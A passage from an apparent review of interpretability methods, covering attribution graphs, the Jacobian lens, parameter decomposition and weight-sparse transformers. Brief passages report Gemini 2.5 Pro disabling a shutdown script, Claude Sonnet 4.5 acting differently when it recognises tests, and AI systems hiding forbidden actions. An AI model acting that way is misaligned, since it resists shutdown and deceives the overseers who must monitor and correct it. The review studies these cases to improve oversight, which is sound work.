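where each UᵢVᵢ is a small linear map and its gate gᵢ is zero on most inputs. A transcoder feature always writes the same vector, up to its strength, whereas a transform's output also depends on the details of x. One transform could in principle turn many states into their capitals, where a transcoder might need a feature for each state. The active transforms add up to something like the map of a polytope, but different inputs can share the parts.

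### Attention and single prompts

Because attention is frozen, the graph doesn't show why the model attends to one token rather than another. On the prompt about Aunt Sally, it shows only that the earlier "Sally" leads to the prediction "Sally", not that the model attends to that token because "Aunt" came before it. The gap is more serious when Haiku has to choose the year World War II ended from 1776, 1945 and 1865, labelled A, B and C. The graph traces the answer "B" to features on the tokens after "(B)", but omits the step of finding that 1945 is correct. Further manual work found three features that seem to mark correct answers, and interventions showed that they matter, but parts of the mechanism remained a guess.

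The query-key attributions of Kamath and colleagues fill part of this gap by splitting an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) goes further and replaces the queries and keys of GPT-2 with transcoders. One transcoder expresses each query as a sum of a few learned vectors, and another does the same for the keys. The attention score is then q̂ₜ · k̂ₛ/8, where 8 is √64, the usual scaling for GPT-2's heads. About 10 to 20 features are active per token on each side, so each link between two tokens involves at most a few hundred pairs.

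Each graph also describes only one prompt. To find connections that hold across prompts, Ameisen and colleagues multiplied the vectors that one feature writes by the direction that another reads. This gives a fixed weight V for each pair, but many of the largest weights connect features that are never active together. Turner, Wu and Batson found the same interference in their one-layer model. A correction uses how often the features are active together:

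corrected weight = V × (average of aₛaₜ) / (average of aₜ).

This adjusted weight is zero for features that are never active together, and using it left many more connections that made sense. But the adjustment also raises some tiny weights just because the features are often active together, and it misses a feature that keeps another one inactive.

This kind of suppression occurs in Haiku, where features for well-known people switch off "can't answer" features. An attribution graph for a question about Michael Jordan omits the "can't answer" features because they are inactive. The researchers found them by comparing questions like this with questions about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

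### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, one of the leading teams in the field, had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why the team now starts from a problem in AI safety and uses whatever method works. The team thought the field had achieved real but partial successes with very incomplete understanding, while near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach. The interviewer Robert Wiblin, summarising Neel Nanda's view, says the most ambitious version of the project is "probably dead".

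The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of features, but could not say what a given error meant for understanding a model. It learned more from practical tests. The team had predicted that classifiers built on a few autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Attempts to make models unlearn information also gave poor results. The team still considers autoencoders useful for finding things nobody thought to look for, such as a hidden goal. When researchers know what they are looking for, the team recommends building a dataset for that purpose instead.

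An audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Lindsey's team at Anthropic shaped this view. In existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. When the auditors subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Directions from sparse autoencoders worked no better than this simple method.

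Some investigations needed no access to activations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

### The Jacobian lens and Anthropic's new priorities

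Anthropic's interpretability team moved in a similar direction a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. It now prioritizes work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and descriptions of what models do at other levels of abstraction.

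One reason he gives is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what led to such behaviour, and the model's outputs may not reveal it.

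Anthropic's Jacobian lens is an example of a coarser description that suits these purposes. For each layer, it lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compute

Jₗ = the average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t

over a thousand prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. The derivative measures how a small change to the residual stream at layer l and position t changes the final residual stream at position t′. The lens then multiplies an activation hₗ by Jₗ, normalises it and applies the unembedding matrix W_U. An older method, the logit lens, omits Jₗ and so assumes that directions mean the same thing in every layer.

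The average is meant to separate a general tendency to mention something from its use in one context, but it can also cancel real effects. If a direction raises the logit of "Austin" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, the lens shows no link between the direction and "Austin".

When Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five and introspect at the same time, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", and removing these representations could bring out harmful behaviour. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the directions that the lens identifies, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning it did not write down. They compare these representations to the "global workspace" in one neuroscience theory, in which the brain makes a small amount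 of information available to many processes.

The lens takes little compute to use, but it mostly finds concepts that fit into a single token, and its results are largely uninterpretable in about the first third of the layers. It may not work equally well on all models. *J-Lens A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens did better at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. Both models are tiny compared with Sonnet 4.5, so this is weak evidence about the findings there, but it casts doubt on the lens as a general correction for early layers. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version that clusters the activations at each layer and fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster. In practice, the clustering mostly serves to discard clusters with poor results, and the final lens is still one linear map per layer.

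### The case for full decomposition

The lens could show "Texas" as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin, but not which parts of the network inferred it or how. A comment in the discussion of *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes this as the difference between finding a model's variables and finding its algorithm. Gurnee and colleagues report that most of a model's features lie outside the part of activation space that the lens covers. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, some of it may be in a form the lens can't show. That possibility makes Lindsey's concern about monitoring a reason to examine the rest of the network too.

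Other critics object to how the pragmatic approach measures success. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that interpretability takes a lot of resources, so if it has to compete with methods that ignore a model's internals, only work that wins the comparison will survive, whether or not it produces understanding. A commenter on the DeepMind post doubted that researchers can plan the most important discoveries around their uses, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how their theories would change the world before inventing them.

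The DeepMind team partly agrees. It cannot rule out that ambitious reverse-engineering would work with more time, and it thinks some of the field should pursue basic science. But it expects too many researchers to choose such work anyway because they enjoy it, and it asks them to check their work regularly on tasks with measurable results. These checks don't have to relate to safety, as long as they test a prediction that could fail.

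Work on features continued as priorities shifted. In 2026, Anthropic published one note on how a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer a model, and another on autoencoders that average over a whole turn of a conversation. Local replacement models match the originals poorly, so there is room for better decompositions. Ameisen and colleagues suggest training replacements to respond to interventions as the original does, instead of only matching its activations. Other researchers split the original weights into components, which avoids replacing the MLPs. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable as they are.

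## Splitting the parameters of a small language model

Transcoders imitate a model's MLPs, so they may reach the same outputs in a different way. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to split the model's own weights into pieces that people can understand. The pieces add up to the original weights, so any selection of them can run in the original architecture. The method applies to both attention layers and MLPs.

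Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* gives the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that look up this fact could form one component, even if they are spread over many neurons in several layers. Goodfire, which developed the latest version of the method, explains in its *Paper Summary* that it should be possible to remove such knowledge on prompts that don't need it without hurting the model's performance.

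### What counts as a component

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set four requirements:

- The components add up to the network's weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Every subset that includes the needed components gives the same output as the whole network.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

The last requirement rules out a trivial solution, since a single component containing the whole network would meet the other three.

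The third requirement is stricter than a test of whether components can be removed together. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 2, and two components contribute +5 and −5 to it. Removing both leaves the logit at 2, so an experimenter who removes them together will conclude that neither is needed. The third requirement counts both as needed on this input, because removing only the first lowers the logit to −3 and removing only the second raises it to 7.

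Without this rule, a decomposition could reproduce the network's predictions on the training data using components unrelated to its mechanisms. For each text, one could invent a component that produces the right output and call it the only one needed there. Removing all the others at once would leave every prediction intact, although the components would amount to a lookup table. Leaving some of the others switched on would spoil the predictions, so the rule excludes such a decomposition. The rule also makes it possible to combine explanations, because if one set of components is enough for one input and another set is enough for a second, the two sets together must be enough for both.

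### From attributions to adversarial masks

In the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (January 2025), each component was as large as the network, so 1,000 components took as much memory as 1,000 networks. For each input, the method used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered, and kept the k components with the highest estimates. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) points out that researchers usually don't know the right k in advance, and that gradients are often poor estimates of causal importance.

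Their stochastic version (June 2025) uses smaller pieces called subcomponents and replaces the top-k rule with learned importances and random ablations. It recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models, including two on which the first version had failed.

On language models, random ablations were not enough. An optimiser could still find combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents whose removal did more damage than random removal. The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore searches for such combinations during training. It writes each weight matrix as

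W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each term uᵢvᵢᵀ is a subcomponent, a matrix of rank one. Given an input h, it outputs uᵢ(vᵢ · h), the vector uᵢ scaled by how far h extends along the direction vᵢ. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that use overlapping directions. Δ is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents leave out.

A second network, trained alongside the subcomponents, takes the model's activations and predicts a causal importance gᵢ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent at each token position. These importances set the limits for an ablation. The model runs with each subcomponent multiplied by a mask

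mᵢ = gᵢ + (1 − gᵢ)rᵢ,

where rᵢ is any number from 0 to 1. If gᵢ is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays intact. If gᵢ is 0.6, the mask can lie anywhere between 0.6 and 1, and if gᵢ is 0, anywhere between 0 and 1. Δ always has an importance of 0, so the model should work with or without it.

Let D(r) be the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the masked model. Training minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

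| Loss | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | the largest D(r) an optimiser can find | 0.5 |
| Stochastic | the average D(r) for random r | 0.5 |
| Importance | the sum over i of gᵢᵖ, averaged over positions | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | the sum over i of gᵢᵖ log₂(1 + nᵢ), averaged over positions | 0.0001 |
| Remainder | the average squared entry of Δ | 10⁷ |

Here nᵢ is the sum of gᵢᵖ over all positions in a batch of texts. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the importance loss closer to a count of the subcomponents in use.

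The frequency loss is included because a rank-one matrix can still do more than one job. Bushnaq and colleagues saw subcomponents that seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether vᵢ · h was strongly positive or strongly negative. Suppose the model needs such a subcomponent at 1,000 positions in a batch, and splitting it would give two that it needs at 500 each. The split would leave the importance loss unchanged but lower the frequency loss, before averaging, from 1,000 × log₂ 1,001 ≈ 9,967 to 1,000 × log₂ 501 ≈ 8,969, so training favours it.

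### How much of the model the subcomponents preserve

The decomposed model has 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the embeddings, and four layers with six attention heads each. The decomposition split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 ended up in use. On average, 205 of those in use, or 2.1%, had an importance above zero at each position.

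The table shows how well the model predicts text with different masks, always without Δ. The last column shows what fraction of the original training run the model had completed when it had the same loss.

| Masks | Loss (nats) | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
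| Only importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The 11.8% figure is the most relevant to an explanation, because that model uses only the roughly 205 subcomponents that are supposed to matter at each position. Random masks do better, but they leave the unneeded subcomponents on average half on, and training optimised for them directly. Bushnaq and colleagues compare their results favourably with a sparse autoencoder that recovered 10% of GPT-4's training compute, because the autoencoder replaced only one layer. However, the percentages are comparable only if both language models had trained for a similar time relative to their size.

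The decomposition did much worse when the optimiser searched longer for damaging masks. On a batch of 128 texts, the divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 nats after 20 steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. At 40 nats, the masked model gives almost no probability to tokens that are likely under the original model. The optimiser could remove only what the importance network had marked as removable, so the decomposition doesn't meet the third requirement as stated.

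Full robustness to ablations may not be desirable. Suppose 1,000 idle circuits add interference to a logit, half of them +0.01 each and half −0.01. These contributions cancel out, and random masks typically move the logit by only about 0.09. But removing just the 500 negative ones moves it by 5, even though the model isn't using any of these circuits. To limit such effects, Bushnaq and colleagues made the optimiser use the same values of r for every text in the batch when they evaluated the decomposition. They have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough, and suggest that it depends on which ablations people will want to perform. They also suspect that much more robustness than they achieved is possible.

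### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also replaced all four of the model's MLPs with transcoders and compared the loss with that of VPD. They counted the active pieces in three ways, because a subcomponent and a transcoder feature contain different numbers of parameters. VPD had the lower loss for a given number of active pieces by all three counts. But VPD trains on the model's final predictions, while transcoders normally train to match each MLP's output. When they trained and evaluated both methods on the same range of objectives, VPD's lead disappeared. VPD still degraded less than the transcoders when the evaluation objective differed from the training objective.

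To test whether the pieces are interpretable, they showed a language model several inputs that activate a piece and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. VPD did about as well as ordinary transcoders when importances below 0.1 were counted as zero. Without this cut-off its scores were far lower, so many of the weakest activations seem to be noise.

The evidence on feature splitting is more favourable. VPD used about the same number of subcomponents when it was given half, twice and four times as many as in the main experiment, and the loss and the number active per position also stayed about the same. The transcoders, by contrast, used more features when they had more available, and a further check confirmed that they were splitting existing ones. The third requirement helps explain the difference, because if VPD split a subcomponent into narrow copies and marked only one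 as needed, random masks would partly switch on the others and make the output too large.

### One behaviour across several heads

Attention heads also fit into this scheme, because VPD decomposes the query and key matrices of all the heads in a layer together. Let uᵢʰ be the part of uᵢ that belongs to head h. The attention score between positions t and s in that head is then

the sum over i and j of (vᵢ · xₜ)(uᵢʰ · uⱼʰ)(vⱼ · xₛ),

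where i runs over query subcomponents and j over key subcomponents. Only the middle factor differs between heads. In this model it also depends on the distance between the two tokens, because the model rotates queries and keys according to position.

In the second layer, one head puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, much like the previous-token head in the induction circuit. Several other heads in the layer also attend to it, though less strongly. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one pair of subcomponents, query 316 and key 329, which interact most strongly at short distances in several heads. Removing query 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other query subcomponents had very little effect. On individual prompts, subtracting the pair's contribution eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head where it was substantial.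 The heads seem to copy information from mostly different parts of the residual stream, but the evidence is weak.

Query 316 also interacts with key 119, which matters on 16% of tokens, mainly punctuation, line breaks and words such as "and". This pair directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at different distances in different heads. A description that assigns one function to each head would therefore miss that a behaviour can span several heads and that a head can take part in several behaviours.

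The model almost always needs the subcomponents for attending to the previous token. It needs query 316 on 96.7% of tokens and key 329 on 99.8%. This may be a problem for VPD, which mostly separates mechanisms by whether the model needs them on different inputs and so has little basis for separating two that are always on. According to a reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the method should be able to separate such circuits in theory but might not yet do so in practice.

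### Six subcomponents or 150?

The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents responsible in two ways. First, they looked for a small set that predicts "her" with all the others turned off, and found one with six subcomponents in two easily understood paths. One path carries information about femaleness from "princess" to "lost" through the last attention layer, and the other responds to the verb "lost" and promotes pronouns. These six alone gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model did.

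Under adversarial masks, where an optimiser could switch the other subcomponents on in any combination, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six subcomponents promote "her" but don't suppress the paths that lead to other words. When the researchers searched again using random and adversarial masks, they needed 150 subcomponents, and the probability still fell to 0.443 under adversarial masks.

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that many published circuits probably omit much of the computation, because researchers found them without adversarial tests. Like the six subcomponents, the IOI circuit outscored the full model in one test. But 150 subcomponents for a single word are hard to understand, and Bushnaq and colleagues explained only the main paths among them.

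### Changing what the model writes

Researchers can also edit subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues found one in the third layer that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but responds little or not at all to the same character elsewhere. They changed its output vector to point towards the token "o", so that the model completed emoticons as surprised faces.

They compared this edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small change to a weight matrix. LoRA trained on ten examples changed nearby text less than the manual edit did, but it changed the rest of the model's behaviour more. With 947 examples, LoRA did better on both measures. The manual edit needed no training, but finding the subcomponent required decomposing the model first. The researchers chose the task because the model had several subcomponents that dealt with emoticons and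 little else, so the result doesn't show how often such edits would work.

### Cost and remaining gaps

Decomposing even this small model took a lot of compute. Judging by its published dimensions, the network that predicts importances has about 540 million parameters, about 19 times the number of weights it helps to explain. Training the decomposition took about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the model, and each batch required several passes through the model. Applying VPD to another model usually means adjusting six settings, three of which tend to need extensive tuning. GPT-3 has about 2,600 times as many parameters as the decomposed model, and Bushnaq and colleagues expect larger models to need a larger importance network and possibly more steps of adversarial search.

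Some of the gaps are conceptual. The subcomponents describe how the weights divide up, but most of a network's complexity comes from how the subcomponents interact at nonlinearities such as the GELU in each MLP. The attribution graphs reduce each interaction to one number that holds for one prompt, so a graph alone is not enough to compute the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues also have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent is, so they use rank and frequency as substitutes. They say they have no reason to think these are the best choice.

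### Sparse weight decomposition

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, proposed a much cheaper way to split a weight matrix in August 2026. They approximate W by a product AB of two matrices that consist largely of zeros, choosing them to minimise

the average of ‖hW − hAB‖² over sample activations h,

with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from some coordinates and writes to others. Like a VPD subcomponent, the unit is a rank-one matrix, but its vectors are sparse. No second network predicts which units matter on a given input. Researchers instead rank the units for each task afterwards and test the top ones by ablation.

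For one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, 16,384 tokens of text were enough to keep the rise in loss below 0.001 nats. Yan and colleagues compared their method with transcoders trained on about two million tokens. On four tasks, including IOI, circuits made of the sparse units reached the same performance with far fewer nonzero weights. This measure favours sparse units, which have about 1,500 nonzero weights each on average, while a dense rank-one piece of the same matrix has 3,840. When Yan and colleagues split the matrix exactly into dense pieces, circuits made of those pieces needed more weights than circuits made of sparse units, which suggests that the sparsity itself reduced the number of weights needed.

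The comparison with VPD is less informative. The original VPD never came close enough to GPT-2's loss, even after 1.6 billion tokens, so Yan and colleagues compared circuits from a modified version. This version learns to reproduce the matrix's output with the importances as masks. Its stated objective includes no random or adversarial ablations, so it doesn't test the main idea behind VPD. The sparse units haven't been tested with such ablations either. Yan and colleagues kept or removed the top-ranked units as a group, which could miss a pair of units whose effects cancel out.

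Errors also build up as more of the model is replaced. Factorising all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small gave a loss of 3.90 nats. Fine-tuning the nonzero entries on 16 million tokens reduced it to 3.44, about the same as the loss of a model trained from scratch with sparse weights on 2.9 billion tokens. But the fine-tuning rewarded good predictions rather than agreement with GPT-2, so the fine-tuned model may have reached this loss by changing the mechanisms it was meant to reveal.

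The choice of units is also partly arbitrary. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that it can depend on the sample text, the starting point and the number of nonzero entries allowed. It also depends on the coordinates of the residual stream, since a rotation that leaves the model's outputs unchanged could turn a sparse vector into a dense one. VPD avoids this problem because its losses don't depend on how many coordinates a subcomponent uses. But Yan and colleagues have applied their method to a much larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, though they replaced only one of its matrices.

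## Reading neurons and weights directly

Transcoders and parameter decomposition first convert a network into new units, which can introduce errors. People could skip this step if they could understand the original neurons and weights. Some researchers train networks with far fewer connections to make this possible. Others argue that the neurons of ordinary language models are already much easier to understand than researchers had assumed.

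### Training with most weights at zero

A neuron in an ordinary transformer reads from and writes to every coordinate of the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers in which each neuron connects to only a few coordinates. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They reduced the number kept over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Training determined which weights survived, and a zeroed weight could return if a later update made it large enough.

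They also zeroed all but the largest quarter of the activations at many points in the network. All the models were trained on Python code, and most had eight layers and a residual stream of width 2,048.

To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two completions, such as a single or a double quotation mark at the end of a string. The nodes in these circuits are much smaller than the attention heads of the IOI circuit. A node is one neuron, one coordinate of a query, key or value, or one coordinate that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a single nonzero weight.

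The pruning method gives each node a number τ. If τ is positive, the node works as usual, and otherwise its activation stays fixed at its average over the training text. An optimiser adjusts these numbers to minimise

task loss + c × (number of nodes kept),

where c sets the price of a node. Removing a node is a sudden jump with no useful gradient, so the optimiser uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct completion.

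At the same task loss, circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense model that predicts code about equally well. Ablating a sparse circuit's few nodes severely damaged performance on its task. The size comparison somewhat favours sparse models because Gao and colleagues mainly count edges, and almost every weight in a dense matrix counts as an edge. A dense circuit would therefore have many more edges than a sparse circuit with the same number of nodes.

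### Quotation marks and brackets

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In code such as `print("hello`, the tokenizer treats the opening bracket and quotation mark as one token, which is `("` here and `('` when the string uses single quotes. One neuron in the first MLP is active on both tokens, so it detects that a string has begun. Another is positive on `("` and negative on `('`, so its sign indicates the type of quotation mark.

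A later attention head uses the string detector as its key and the type as its value. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to where the string began and copies the type from there. The sign of the copied value determines which closing mark the model predicts. The two neurons and the head's key and value coordinates have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Some, but not all, of the circuit's nodes had the same meaning throughout ordinary code.

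Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket and averages these marks over all the tokens so far. If each mark has strength 1, a nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens gives an average of 0.2, and a flat list with one gives 0.1. But two opening brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The unpruned sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a code comment also caused the sparse model to make the error expected from the circuit.

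These errors are better evidence than a low task loss because they concern the whole model, on inputs that weren't used for pruning. But Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. They doubt that anyone could have traced the bracket circuit's connections without examples of the task.

### What sparsity costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Making a model sparser without changing its total size gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making it wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both, but Gao and colleagues could not get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They expect such models will probably never match the most capable ones. In *the difference between activation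 sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the extra compute a "terrible cost" but accepts it because the remaining connections are certain to contain no interference.

One response is to use a sparse model to study a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside "bridges", small maps before every attention and MLP layer that convert a dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. They also trained for good predictions when one model ran the early layers and the other ran the rest.

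In a test with four-layer models, changing the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark from double to single and sending the change across the bridge made the dense model much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. A similar change to the representation of whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both results suggest that the two models represent the same variables, but the dense model could still compute them differently.

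Instead of limiting the number of weights, researchers can limit the number of active neurons. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests this by having a language model describe a neuron and then use the description to sort 20 new passages, half of which activate it. The average accuracy was 0.866, 43% higher than for a dense model with the same loss. That puts the dense model at about 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

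### Circuits that pruning invents

A circuit can also be small because of the pruning method rather than the model. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) trained similar models on simple English stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, even when size was measured in nodes, though the advantage was weaker and less consistent on one of the three tasks. Drori then looked for signs that the circuits differ from what the models do.

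In one task, the model reads a name and an action and has to produce "he" or "she". Drori replaced the correct answers with nonsense, "is" for male names and "when" for female names. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the nonsense answers more than 95% of the time. The real task needed about 10 nodes, so the method favours real behaviour, but it can also produce a circuit for something the model never does.

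Circuits pruned for real tasks could also work differently from the original model. In one model, an attention head attended strongly to the name. Pruning removed the head's queries and keys, so it attended to all tokens equally. The circuit still worked because it kept only value coordinates that are active on names. Some nodes also changed meaning. One responded to female names in the pruned model but to male names in the original.

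The clearest failure involved prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the answer is "him". Every prompt used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could choose the pronoun from the first name's gender or from the opposite of the second name's gender. When both names had the same gender, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. But many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, so they had used the wrong rule.

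These results do not show that Gao and colleagues' circuits are equally bad. Drori mostly set ablated nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, but later thought that setting them to their average values might have been more faithful. The pronoun task would then need about 100 nodes. The bracket circuit also predicted errors of the full model, which an invented mechanism would be unlikely to do. Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself.

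In a comment on the post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition attributed such failures to ablated nodes whose effects cancel out. The researcher recommended random or adversarial ablations like those in VPD. They suspected that recent work on neurons might have the same weakness, but had not checked.

### One weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked when a single weight matters, rather than starting with a task. They set one MLP weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short rules describing those places. One rule was "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

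To score a rule, they switched the weight back on only where the rule holds. If L₀ is the model's normal loss, L₁ its loss without the weight and L_f its loss with the weight active only where rule f holds, then

recovery = (L₁ − L_f) / (L₁ − L₀).

The "inverse" score is the same quantity with the weight active only where the rule fails. A weight passes if recovery is at least 75%, the inverse is at most 25%, and the rule holds at no more than half of all positions. Removing the "import" weight raised the loss by 0.00042. Its rule had a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%, so almost all of the weight's effect was at those two words.

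The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. The two story models, both from Drori, have the same architecture, so the dense one is a control for the sparse one. Pythia-70m is a small dense model trained on general text.

| Model | Same text as the rule | New text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
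| Dense, stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The 12% rate for Pythia would have looked like a modest success without the dense models and the repeated samples for comparison. Part of the gap may still come from the measurement, because a single weight in a dense model seldom changes the loss by more than the noise, which would make even a good rule hard to confirm. Changing the language model that writes the rules shifted the rates by up to about 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the four models.

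Weights can be more specific than the neurons they belong to. In the code model, one neuron with nine nonzero input weights is active on numbers. The rules for these weights distinguish numbers with one, two and three digits, which the label "detects digits" would miss. However, a rule describes only where a weight matters, not what it computes there. The rules also use just a few neighbouring tokens, so they cannot express a condition like "inside an open string". Most nonzero weights had no reliable rule, even in the best model.

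### Was the evidence for superposition misread?

None of this helps with ordinary networks unless their own parts are also understandable. Cammarata's October 2026 essay argues that they are, and that researchers turned to learned features because they misread a few early examples. Some of these came from InceptionV1, the image classifier in which Black and colleagues studied polytopes. The most famous was a neuron in an image classifier that seemed to detect both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Almost no neuron in InceptionV1's last layer seemed to have a clear meaning. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network short of neurons stores unrelated things together.

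Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, without changing its size or training data. He judges 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer of the retrained network to be easily interpretable. If neurons had combined unrelated things because the network had too few of them, retraining at the same size should not have helped. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the larger networks distinguished kinds of car, while neurons in the smaller ones covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, but did not start to combine unrelated things.

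Cammarata also withdraws an example he helped publish. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a car detector that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. They assumed that the network stored information about the car there for later neurons to use. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

For language models, he relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. A neuron in this model can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and he counts each sign, or "pole", separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he had started found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Both the models and the tools have changed since then, so we can't tell how much each contributed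 to the difference.

He thinks many of the remaining mixtures come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts detecting things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think the mixture was arbitrary.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. The retraining is an experiment, although it relies on his judgement of what is easy to interpret. The 90% figure is a rough estimate, which he says depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one accepts as a single thing. He extrapolates from cases he has followed to the claim that recursive generalization explains most mixed neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* showed that superposition can occur, and the essay doesn't refute this. The dispute is about how much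 of it occurs in the neurons of real networks.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position in between. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where compression is needed far more, but not in MLP neurons, where she thinks interference would cause too much noise. She also points out that VPD found fewer active MLP subcomponents than there are MLP neurons. This is weak evidence, because the subcomponents VPD marked as needed preserved only about a tenth of the model's training compute, and VPD may have missed many mechanisms.

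If Linsefors is right, the weights would not be easy to read even if the neurons were understandable, because connections through the residual stream would still have the interference that Turner, Wu and Batson describe.

### The strongest activations in Qwen3.6

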